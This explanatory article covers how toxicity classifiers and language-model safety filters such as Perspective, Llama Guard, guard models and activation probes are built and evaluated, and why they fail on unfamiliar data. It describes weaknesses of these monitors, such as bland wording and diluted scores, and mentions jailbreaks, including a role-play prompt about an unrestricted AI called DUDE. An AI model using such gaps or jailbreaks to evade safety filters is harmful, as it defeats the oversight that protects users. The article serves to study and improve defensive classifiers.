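# What the brittleness of toxicity classifiers teaches about safety classifiers for language models

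## What are toxicity classifiers and language-model safety filters?

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that scores text for how rude, abusive or hateful it is. Websites use these classifiers to sort comments that human moderators have no time to read. A safety filter applies the same principle to a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. It screens what people type to the chatbot, what the chatbot answers, or the documents that developers train the model on. It also has to cover far more than insults, since instructions for making a nerve agent may contain no rude words.

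The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 and has run free of charge since. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it, and puts its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw built the service for comment sections, but language-model developers soon began using it too. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's engineering lead Lucy Vasserman named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had used it to check their models' output and reduce harmful training data. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

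### How a toxicity classifier is made

Perspective grew out of a joint project with the Wikimedia Foundation on personal attacks among Wikipedia editors, which Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) documented in *Ex Machina*. They randomly sampled 37,611 comments from 63 million on the discussion pages of English Wikipedia. Only 0.9% were attacks, too few to train a classifier on, so they added 78,126 comments that users blocked for attacking others had written around the time of each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks, which raised the share in the whole labelled set to 11.7%.

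At least ten crowd workers then judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. They disagreed a good deal, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is unanimity.

This simple model represented each comment as counts of short character sequences, and training adjusted the weights on those counts to bring its scores as close as possible to the workers' labels. In the best version, the target was the share of workers who saw an attack, so a comment that seven out of ten workers considered an attack had a target of 0.7. The model was given no definition of an attack, so training used whatever features correlated with the label. On Wikipedia, one important feature was the string "thank", presumably because people seldom thank someone they are insulting. This is a surface cue, meaning a word, phrase or format that correlates with a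 label in the training data but isn't what makes text harmful. On Wikipedia, these cues worked well enough for the classifier to outperform the combined judgement of three crowd workers.

To turn a score between 0 and 1 into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a comment. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425, the point at which false alarms and missed attacks balance.

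### Counting the errors

The error rates at that threshold, scaled to 100,000 random Wikipedia comments, give the following counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 567 | 333 | 900 |
| No attack | 333 | 98,767 | 99,100 |
| Total | 900 | 99,100 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags, here 567 of 900, or 0.63. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, also 567 of 900, because this threshold produces equal numbers of false positives and false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the classifier flags, 333 of 99,100, or 0.0034. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is also 0.63. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is unsafe, 0.9% in this table.

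Accuracy is not on the list because it barely distinguishes this classifier from a program that never flags anything. The classifier gets 99.3% of comments right, and the program would get 99.1%.

Raising the threshold lowers recall and usually raises precision. To get a measure that does not depend on one threshold, researchers plot precision against recall at every threshold and report the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier.

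Calibration is how closely a classifier's stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. About 80% of the comments that a calibrated toxicity classifier scores at 0.8 are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not. Suppose a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity there, or odds of nine to one. In a comment section where one comment in a hundred is toxic, the same score would mean odds of 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%. Researchers have nonetheless turned these scores into yes-or-no labels at round thresholds such as 0.7, often without reporting which threshold they used.

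### Where classifiers surround a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It learns to do this in pretraining, when developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, most of them from the web. Developers use classifiers from before pretraining until long after the model's release.

A pretraining-data filter is a classifier or word list used to remove documents before a model trains on them. For example, Google and DeepMind reported scoring their datasets with Perspective and removing the text it flagged, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Filtering mistakes are hard to detect afterwards because the model never trains on the removed text.

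Once the model is in use, an input filter screens the user's message and an output filter screens the reply. Each catches things the other misses. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* explains that blocking a bad request early saves the cost of running the main model, while only an output check can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. However, the system may have to hold text back until the output check is done. Many recent models also write out long reasoning before they answer, which adds another text to screen. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that described ways to hide mace from airport security in its reasoning, then refused to explain how to do it in its answer.

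A flagged request is not always refused. When a biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 flags a request, the system sends it to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

The main attraction of probes is that they avoid the expense of running a second language model over every conversation. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of the text. As the model processes a message, it computes a long list of numbers for each token. The simplest probe multiplies each list by a fixed set of weights, adds up the products, averages the results over all tokens and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate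 that their probes for detecting cyberattack requests cost less than a ten-thousandth of what a language model doing the same job would. They also describe a cascade that lets through requests scoring below a lower threshold, flags those scoring above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. When the language model checked about 8% of requests, the cascade had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has deployed probes of this kind on Gemini.

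Researchers also use classifiers to evaluate language models. A model writes thousands of replies, and a classifier counts the harmful ones. Of the 223 papers that Hartmann and colleagues sorted by how they used Perspective, 61 used it to grade or probe language models and 29 used it to filter the models' training data. Harmful replies that the classifier misses are left out of the published safety figure, and a model whose training data was filtered with the same classifier will tend to look safer than it is.

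### Llama Guard and the models that followed

A guard model is a separate model that labels a language model's prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Most follow the pattern set by Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) considered reusing moderation tools like Perspective but found them inadequate. The tools did not distinguish between a user asking for something and an assistant providing it. Each enforced one fixed policy, the written rules and categories that define what counts as unsafe. Outsiders could not retrain the tools, and the underlying models were small.

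Their alternative was to take a language model, the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and fine-tune it (that is, train it further) to do classification as a writing task. The guard's input has four parts:

- an instruction to assess either the user's message or the assistant's reply
- the policy, as a numbered list of categories with a plain description of what each one permits and forbids
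- the conversation
- the required format of the answer

The guard then outputs "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token. If the token is "unsafe", a second line lists the numbers of the violated categories. Since a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the probability that the first token is "unsafe" serves as the score, and an operator can set a threshold on it as with a toxicity score. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant recommends stealing one from a zoo. The question is harmless but the answer falls under criminal planning, and a tool that scores single comments cannot make that distinction.

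The policy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. For training data, the team took the opening messages from conversations Anthropic had collected from people trying to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. An internal Llama model wrote new replies, some compliant and some refusing, and Meta's in-house red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses) labelled both the prompts and the replies. The resulting dataset had 13,997 prompts, each with a response. The prompts are spread unevenly across the categories, with 3,915 on criminal planning but only 166 on guns and illegal weapons and 89 on suicide and self-harm. The team split the data at random, three-quarters for training and one-quarter for testing, so the test score for self-harm prompts must be based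 on about 22 examples.

During training, the team also altered the policy given to the model. They sometimes deleted categories that the example did not violate, and sometimes deleted the ones it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers to keep the model from memorising them. These changes were meant to make the guard's answer depend on the policy it was given, so that a customer could supply a different one.

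The random split cannot test how far that works, because the test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, with replies from the same model and labels from the same team. Llama Guard had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.945 on its own test prompts, compared with 0.626 on ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot.

Later guard models kept the same general design but changed parts of it. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) trained one model to judge whether a request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Refusals need their own label because a harmless response can be either a good answer or a needless refusal. If someone asks how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), the correct command and a refusal that lectures them about violence both count as safe. The training set of 86,759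 items includes many jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a request to get it past a model's safeguards. Three people labelled each test item, and their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.55 for harmful requests and 0.50 for harmful responses.

Google's ShieldGemma checks text against one rule at a time, such as a ban on hate speech, and outputs "Yes" or "No" for whether the text violates it. The score is essentially the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Most of the training examples were synthetic (written by another language model), and three human raters decided each label by majority vote (*ShieldGemma*, 2024).

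Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, introduced in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), is a much bigger project, with over 1.19 million training samples and support for 119 languages and dialects. It adds a third label, "controversial", for content that one application would allow and another would not. To find such content, its developers trained pairs of models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples and looked for items that the two models classified differently. An operator can treat controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). A second version classifies the reply at every token as it is being written, so the system can stop it midway. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (November 2026), a short policy text precedes the conversation, and a small classifying layer on top of the language model replaces the written label.

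OpenAI went furthest toward flexible policies with gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that takes whatever policy the operator supplies and writes out its reasoning to reach a label. This approach is slower and sometimes less accurate. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still perform better, and that OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that a similar internal model examines.

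Putting the policy in a guard model's prompt lets the person who writes the prompt decide what counts as toxic, a decision Jigsaw made for everyone who used Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues remark that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its model.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier was built on and the data it is applied to. The term covers at least four situations, which need different fixes.

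The inputs can change while the right label for any given text stays the same. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short messages performed badly on very long ones. An attack request in the middle of a long document is still an attack request, but a score that averages over all tokens dilutes it. The remedies are more varied training data or a better design, such as one that uses the highest-scoring stretch of text instead of the average.

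The base rate can change even if each text looks familiar. Suppose the Wikipedia classifier always kept its recall of 0.63 and its false positive rate of 0.0034. On random comments, 0.9% of which are attacks, its precision is 63%. On a mix like the labelled set, with 11.7% attacks, precision would be 96%. If attacks were ten times rarer than on Wikipedia, precision would fall to about 14%, and six in seven flags would be false alarms. Test sets for guard models often contain a far larger share of unsafe material than real traffic does. In Llama Guard's prompts, 48% are labelled unsafe, compared with roughly 7% in ToxicChat, according to Artificial Analysis. The mix also matters in training. Qwen3Guard's developers found that doubling the share of safe examples made the model more permissive on borderline cases. Changing the threshold can correct some of this if the new base rate is known.

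The same label can also mean different things in different datasets. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people out of the discussion, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, its instructions to annotators let either condition suffice. Other researchers have used the toxicity score to measure hate speech, which is a different concept because it concerns attacks on people for characteristics such as race or religion. Changing the classifier's threshold can't fix this mismatch, because the classifier may be reproducing the labels it was trained on correctly. Researchers have to relabel the data or stop making the comparison.

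A policy change is like a change in the label's meaning, but deliberate and written down. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the rules to allow benign uses and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, this cut biology-related diversions to the weaker model by about 85%. A question about a lab result that was blocked one month was allowed the next. A toxicity classifier's policy is stored in its weights, so changing the policy requires retraining. A guard model that takes its policy from the prompt might need only a new prompt, if its answers actually follow the text.

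Moving a classifier from one benchmark to another usually changes the texts, the share of unsafe items, the annotators and the rules all at once, so a lower score does not show which change caused the drop. In live use, there may be no score to reveal a drop. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until someone labels fresh traffic, which can take days or weeks.

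Like the older toxicity classifiers, guard models learn from labelled examples, their labellers disagree, and someone has to choose a threshold. But guard models start from language models that have learned far more from text than counts of character sequences could capture. They can also take the surrounding conversation as input, and many are given written rules. These advantages might remove some of the old weaknesses and leave others untouched, so the question is which failures of the older classifiers to expect in the newer ones.

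## How did abuse detectors fare on data they were not trained on?

Researchers usually test an abuse detector on held-out examples from its own dataset, as Meta did with Llama Guard. A cross-dataset test is harder because researchers train the detector on one dataset and test it on another. In *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), Yin and Zubiaga reviewed cross-dataset tests run since 2018 and found that scores nearly always fell. In one, by Gröndahl and colleagues, two neural networks lost more than 30 points (0.30) of macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the abusive and harmless classes) between Twitter hate speech datasets. In *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), Yin and Zubiaga put the most common loss at 20 to 40 points.

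Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, ran the test with BERT, a Google language model that researchers routinely fine-tuned for classification. They took four sets of English tweets and reduced the labels to abusive or harmless. "Abusive" covers racist or sexist tweets in the Waseem-Hovy set, hate speech or offensive language in the Davidson set, hateful or abusive tweets in the Founta set, and offensive tweets in OLID. The macro-F1 scores were as follows.

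| Training data | Tested on Waseem-Hovy | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem-Hovy | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| OLID | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The fairest comparison is within a column, where every model is tested on the same tweets. Models trained on other datasets score 2 to 41 points lower than the model trained on that column's dataset, a wider range than the 2 to 30 points in Yin and Zubiaga's review. Comparing scores within a row can mislead because some test sets are easier than others. The OLID model, for example, scores 14 points higher on Founta's tweets than on OLID's.

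The worst result came from testing the Waseem-Hovy model on Davidson's tweets. It classified 56% of them correctly, whereas labeling every tweet abusive would have been right 77% of the time. Part of the reason is that many of the original Waseem-Hovy tweets were no longer on Twitter. Only 17 racist ones were left when Swamy and colleagues downloaded the set, so they had in effect trained the model to detect sexism.

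Classifiers trained on Founta work well on OLID, and vice versa, probably because the two datasets contain similar material. Swamy and colleagues searched Founta's roughly 100,000 tweets for the terms used to collect OLID and got about 6,600 hits.

### Topics, authors and websites

Like Wulczyn and colleagues, most people who build abuse datasets search for abuse instead of relying on a random sample. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) showed how this can affect a classifier in *Detection of Abusive Language*. Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for terms likely to appear near abuse and collected many tweets about whether women should commentate on football. "Commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse in their data.

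Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on this set and gave it 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were abusive.

They also deleted 25 such topic words from the dataset, then trained and tested again. F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7, so the score on the original dataset had also depended on these words. The true effect is probably larger, since they picked the 25 by hand from the top 100 words and left any other topic words in.

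The cross-dataset test covered six datasets. Three were sampled almost at random, and classifiers trained on one of these scored between 70 and 86 on the other two. The other three datasets were topic-driven, and every pairing that involved one of them scored below 70. This comparison is weaker evidence than the football test because the near-random datasets also contained more openly abusive words, which are easier to detect in any dataset.

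Another problem with the Waseem-Hovy dataset was that two users had written 65% of its hateful tweets, as *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) showed. A program that only recognised those two users would have scored about 87 on the dataset.

Arango and colleagues re-examined two classifiers with published F1 scores of 93 and 94. Test data had leaked into training and inflated both scores. In one case, the developers had copied each hateful tweet several times before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets. Fixing the leaks lowered macro-F1 to 73 and 80. On a different Twitter dataset, the classifiers scored 47 and caught only about 13% of the hateful tweets. When the researchers returned to the original dataset and kept each user's tweets together in either the training or the test set,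 the scores were 44 and 35.

They then tried to fix the problem by capping each user at 250 tweets per class and adding hateful tweets from the Davidson set. F1 for the hateful class on the outside dataset rose from about 21 to 53 for one classifier and 62 for the other, but the share of harmless tweets that the classifiers wrongly flagged also rose, from 4–7% to 58–68%. Macro-F1 improved by only 4 to 7 points. Because they made both changes at once, it is hard to say how much of this gain came from the cap.

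Harmless training examples can be as skewed as abusive ones. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) applied a topic model, which groups texts by the words they share, to an expanded version of the Wikipedia comments used to train Perspective. It found that 54% of the comments were about topics such as deleting articles, citing sources and image copyright. A classifier can learn from these comments that such discussions are harmless, but this doesn't help it classify tweets.

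So they removed the harmless comments on these topics, fine-tuned BERT on the rest and tested it on tweets. As the table shows, the classifier then classified a higher percentage of each kind of tweet in the test correctly.

| Type of tweet | All Wikipedia comments | Harmless Wikipedia-specific comments removed |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 94 | 96 |
| Hateful | 62 | 67 |
| Racist | 35 | 40 |
| Sexist | 26 | 30 |
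| Harmless | 96 | 97 |

The score on Wikipedia stayed at 0.89. The gains on tweets are small but informative, because the classifier improved on both abusive and harmless tweets. Changing only the ratio of toxic to harmless comments in training made it better on one and worse on the other.

That trade-off may also explain why two studies disagree. Swamy and colleagues concluded that datasets with a larger share of abuse transfer better, but the datasets that transferred best in Wiegand and colleagues' test had the smallest shares. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko found that going from one harmless comment per toxic one to about ten changed macro-F1 only from 0.896 to 0.899, even though the classifier missed many more of the hateful, racist and sexist tweets. Tripling the training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments at a fixed ratio made no difference to the average results.

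### Clashing definitions

The same table shows a much bigger gap between types of abuse than between the two training sets. The classifier caught 94% of the tweets that Founta's annotators called "abusive", a label close to the Wikipedia annotators' broad notion of toxicity, but only 26% of the sexist tweets. Definitions can't explain the whole gap, since Wikipedia comments also contain few examples of sexism to learn from, and many sexist tweets contain no abusive words.

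The written instructions do conflict, though. According to Yin and Zubiaga's review, Waseem and Hovy counted a tweet as hateful if it used a racist or sexist slur. Davidson and colleagues told their annotators that an offensive word was not enough to make a tweet hateful and that they should consider the context. Basile and colleagues counted only hate against women or immigrants.

In 2021, Fortuna and colleagues trained 1,698 classifiers on different datasets and with different methods to measure how well they transferred to other data. *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets* (Jin, Wanner and colleagues, 2023) summarises their finding that classifiers transferred worse when class definitions were inconsistent or when they scored poorly on the dataset they were trained on. Models built on transformers, the neural-network design behind BERT and today's chatbots,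 had better potential to transfer than older methods, probably because of the amount of text they were pretrained on.

### Slurs and identity terms

Pretrained classifiers still relied on slurs and swear words. In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga sorted the tweets in three datasets by whether they contained any of about 1,800 such words. In the Founta set, 83% of the tweets with a listed word had an abusive or offensive label, compared with 8% of the tweets without one. The words are a strong but unreliable surface cue, because 46% of the tweets labelled hate speech, the set's most serious category, contained none of them.

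They then fine-tuned BERT on each dataset. On tweets without a listed word, the models strongly tended to predict "harmless", whatever the true label. They also flagged harmless tweets that contained swearing, most often when the training data tied the words closely to the labels. The Davidson set had many harmless tweets with swearing, and the model trained on it made this mistake much less often. This suggests that the right counterexamples in training can make a model rely less on a cue.

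Names for groups of people can become cues in the same way. In one of the datasets that Wiegand and colleagues examined, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. In another, common Arabic first names were associated with abuse. A classifier that learns these associations will flag people for mentioning who they are. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports a related problem with dialect. Classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets flagged African-American English at substantially higher rates.

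There is good evidence that website-specific topics, clashing definitions and slurs still caused problems for fine-tuned transformers, because those experiments used BERT. The football experiment used a simple word-based classifier, and Arango and colleagues used older recurrent networks. Their experiment doesn't test whether BERT can learn to recognise a prolific author's style, though it would be surprising if it could not.

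### Tests with large language models

The best recent test is by Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, on 36 English hate speech datasets with about 650,000 examples, and tested it on 17 tasks from nine of those datasets. The average score, mostly macro-F1, was 70.3. They then trained nine more versions, each time leaving out the training examples from one of the test datasets. The average on the left-out datasets was 56.4, about 14 points lower, even though each version had trained on the other 35 datasets. Qwen3-4B scored 50.4 without any of this training, and GPT5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 55.3.

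However, the loss varied widely between tasks. Five of the 17 tasks only require deciding whether a text is hateful, sexist or offensive. On those, leaving out the home dataset lowered the average score by only 5 points, from 78 to 73, and GPT5-mini scored about 75 with only a prompt. Much of the remaining loss came from tasks with finer categories, such as different kinds of sexism. Often no other dataset in the collection used the same categories, so a model had little chance to learn them. For yes-or-no detection, then, the old problem looks much smaller than it did with BERT, although some of these public datasets may have been in the models' pretraining data.

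In three tasks, the model had to decide whether the abuse had a particular target. It did worse on these tasks after training on the other datasets than with no training at all. Edman and colleagues suggest that differences in annotation guidelines or collection methods may be the cause. About half the training examples in one dataset were targeted, compared with 85% and 88% in the other two.

*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) also found that larger models transferred better between datasets of implicit hate speech, which conveys hate without openly abusive words. Training only a simple layer on top of a large model, instead of adjusting the whole model, lowered scores by less than 2 points on the dataset used for training and by up to 7 on others. A probe works in much the same way, so testing on its own dataset might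 overstate how well it handles other data more than the same test would for a fully fine-tuned guard. In November 2026, *PersonaHate* still described strong scores on the training dataset with poor transfer to others as a common failure of hate speech detectors.

### Four predictions for guard models

If guard models have inherited these weaknesses, their scores should fall on data unlike their training data. A model trained on examples from the outside benchmark is a better baseline for measuring that fall than the guard's score on its own test set, because the outside benchmark may just be harder. Reading down the columns of Swamy and colleagues' table gives this comparison. Guard models may also have a version of the prolific-author problem, since Llama Guard could have learned the style of the one model that wrote its training replies. A loss of about 5 points, as in Edman and colleagues'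 yes-or-no tasks, would suggest that the old problem has mostly gone away, while a loss of 20 or more would suggest that it remains.

Two guards, or a guard and a benchmark, will probably also label content differently where their policies differ, even if each applies its own policy correctly. Researchers can check whether policy differences explain the conflicting labels by relabelling the disputed items under one policy, or by putting the benchmark's policy in the guard's prompt. This should remove the disagreements that come from the definitions and leave the real mistakes.

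Surface cues will probably lead safety classifiers to flag harmless questions that contain frightening words and miss harmful requests in bland language. Average scores on ordinary benchmarks won't reveal these errors if the cue and the harm usually occur together. Testing for them requires pairs of texts in which one paraphrases the other, or in which a small edit changes the meaning.

Finally, we should expect a guard to flag harmless messages from some groups of people more often than from others at the same threshold. Testing this requires messages from each group that people have already judged to be harmless, and a separate false positive rate for each group. Comparing how often the guard flags each group's messages overall is not enough because, as Yin and Zubiaga point out, this assumes that every group writes abusive messages equally often.

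## Do detectors trained on social media work on chatbot conversations?

The tests described so far applied detectors trained on one collection of online posts to another. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on messages that people had typed to Vicuna, an openly available chatbot, in a public demo between 30 March and 12 April 2023. Lin and colleagues kept only the first message of each conversation and dropped very short and non-English ones, which left 10,166 messages.

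Four researchers labelled the messages, using a definition of undesired content from a 2019 competition on offensive social media posts. They judged 7.1% of the messages toxic and gave an extra label to the 1.75% that were jailbreaks. To save work, they counted any message that Perspective scored below about 0.04 as harmless without reading it, which covered 4,668 of the first 7,599. On a trial set, this would have missed only one of 48 toxic messages. Any toxic messages missed this way were the ones Perspective scored lowest, so the benchmark is slightly easier for Perspective than the real traffic was.

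Existing detectors did badly on the half of the data set aside for testing. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 90.9 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84.3 | 11.7 | 20.6 | 10.5 |
| ToxDectRoberta (trained on tweets) | 75.9 | 22.4 | 34.6 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT (trained on posts from banned Reddit communities) | 6.3 | 77.3 | 11.6 | 60.5 |

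HateBERT looks like the exception on recall, but it flagged so much that random flagging would have had higher precision.

Perspective's recall of 2.7% is partly due to the threshold, which Lin and colleagues set at the recommended 0.7. Inan and colleagues later evaluated detectors on ToxicChat using the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. Perspective had 0.53 and OpenAI's service 0.59, not far below Llama Guard's 0.63, while random scores would give about 0.07. So Perspective ranked toxic messages above most harmless ones, but it gave nearly all the toxic messages scores below 0.7. A website that had labelled some of its own traffic could have chosen a much better threshold, but it still would not have had a good detector, because no threshold cleanly separated toxic messages from harmless ones in the trial data.

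A fairer test changes only the training data. Lin and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on several older datasets and on the other half of ToxicChat.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Twitter | 22.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 |
| Jigsaw's online comments | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 |
| ToxiGen (text written by GPT-3) | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (sentences from the web) | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 |
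| ConvAbuse (conversations with older chatbots) | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| All of these plus movie reviews | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 |
| ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 |

Even detectors trained on the best of the older datasets score 20 points lower than those trained on ToxicChat, and detectors trained on the tweets score more than 50 points lower. These scores cover only the toxic class, whereas most of the cross-dataset results in the previous section were macro-F1, which also counts the much easier harmless class. In macro-F1, the loss is roughly 11 points for ConvAbuse and 30 for the tweets. BERT lost about as much between sets of tweets, so the same failure occurs on chatbot conversations, at least for models of this size. Guard models built on much larger language models have since scored higher on ToxicChat.

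### Requests instead of attacks

One toxic message that Lin and colleagues give as an example reads, "Could you please provide an IQ ranking based on people's races? Thanks!" It contains no insult or slur. The early Wikipedia classifier had learned to treat "thank" as a sign of a harmless comment, which is misleading here.

A social media post harms people when they read it. With a chatbot, most of the harm is in the answer the user is asking for, so an input filter has to predict what that answer would contain. Jailbreaks make this harder. Another example asks the chatbot to play a different AI model called DUDE that can do anything, and doesn't mention any harmful subject. Lin and colleagues expected the chatbot's reply to reveal the harm, but adding it to the classifier's input raised F1 only from 72.1 to 72.6, well within the noise.

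Users sometimes insult chatbots, but this accounts for little of what moderation services flag. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues released a million conversations from the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, with the output of OpenAI's moderation service for every message. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), Zeng, Hasan and He checked the English conversations with a second detector, a list of word patterns for insults, threats and jailbreak commands aimed at the chatbot. A Claude model then judged 223 messages that OpenAI's service had flagged for harassment or hate but the word list had not, and classified only 8.1% as directed at the assistant. Most of the others asked it for toxic content, such as racist jokes.

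The word list flagged many jailbreak commands that contain nothing toxic. OpenAI's harassment and hate categories caught only 10% of the messages the list flagged, partly because only about 40% of the list's flags were correct.

Sexual content is the largest category of flagged messages in chat logs, ahead of insults and hate. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their logs. Of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation service flagged, 88.5% were sexual. A "toxicity rate" for chatbot users therefore mostly measures requests for erotica, and it depends heavily on whether the policy forbids them.

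### How OpenAI built its moderation service

Before ToxicChat existed, OpenAI researchers had reported that models trained on public datasets performed poorly on messages from OpenAI's customers (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*). These messages were usually much longer than tweets or Wikipedia comments and often contained worked examples for the language model to imitate.

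The team measured the gap by training on about 90,000 public examples, then adding 69,000 synthetic ones, then 60,000 labelled customer messages. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve on customer traffic.

| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic data | Plus customer messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Hate | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Violence | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
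| Harassment | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Self-harm | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.62 |

In every category, the customer messages helped more than the slightly larger batch of synthetic examples, so more data alone doesn't explain the gains. Conflicting definitions can't fully explain them either, because OpenAI's own annotators had labelled part of the public set.

Customer messages were hard to use because so few of them were harmful. In one sample of prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At that rate, an annotator would have to read about 6,000 random prompts to find one hateful threat. OpenAI used active learning, in which the current model's scores help people choose what to label next. In each round of an experiment, the model scored 500,000 customer messages and the team selected about 2,000. Some were random, some had high scores, and some had scores near 0.5, where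 the model's predictions were least certain. About 40% of the messages selected this way were undesired, compared with 3.4% of random ones. The method can still miss harmful messages that the model scores near 0, because only the random portion can include them.

The team also tried to narrow the gap without labels, using domain adversarial training. A small second network, the critic, reads the classifier's internal representation of each text and tries to give public texts and customer messages different average scores. The classifier is then trained to minimise

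L<sub>c</sub> + λL<sub>d</sub>,

where L<sub>c</sub> is its ordinary classification loss, L<sub>d</sub> is the largest difference in average score that the critic can find, and λ is a weight, here 0.01. This favours features that look the same in both kinds of text. With only public labels, it raised the self-harm score from 0.06 to 0.28. Once the training data included labelled customer messages, it made little difference (0.62 to 0.63) and lowered the score for hate from 0.84 to 0.82. It is a useful stopgap for a developer with traffic but no labels.

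Some of the gap came from surface cues specific to social media. Staff testing the model found that it gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets. It also rated the phrase "black women" as hateful. The synthetic examples were partly meant to fix these errors. They used the same sentence for groups of people and for ordinary objects, so that calling an ethnic group selfish counted as hateful but calling a black blanket selfish counted as harmless.

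Despite all this work, the same service caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages in ToxicChat the following year. The lack of a jailbreak category in its policy explains little of this result, since the service caught about the same share of jailbreaks as of toxic messages overall.

### Why Meta did not reuse moderation services

When Meta built Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues rejected existing moderation services partly because their policies were fixed. They added that moderation of human posts mostly targets hate speech, while language models can cause many other kinds of harm.

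The results show how much the policy alone matters. On prompts about guns and illegal weapons, OpenAI's service scored 0.04 and Perspective 0.05, compared with 0.80 for Llama Guard. Neither service was built to detect these prompts, because neither had a category for weapons. On violence and hate, which all three cover, the scores were much closer: 0.67 for OpenAI's service, 0.58 for Perspective and 0.86 for Llama Guard. Even this comparison favours Llama Guard, because the test set was its own.

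### How toxic are chatbot conversations?

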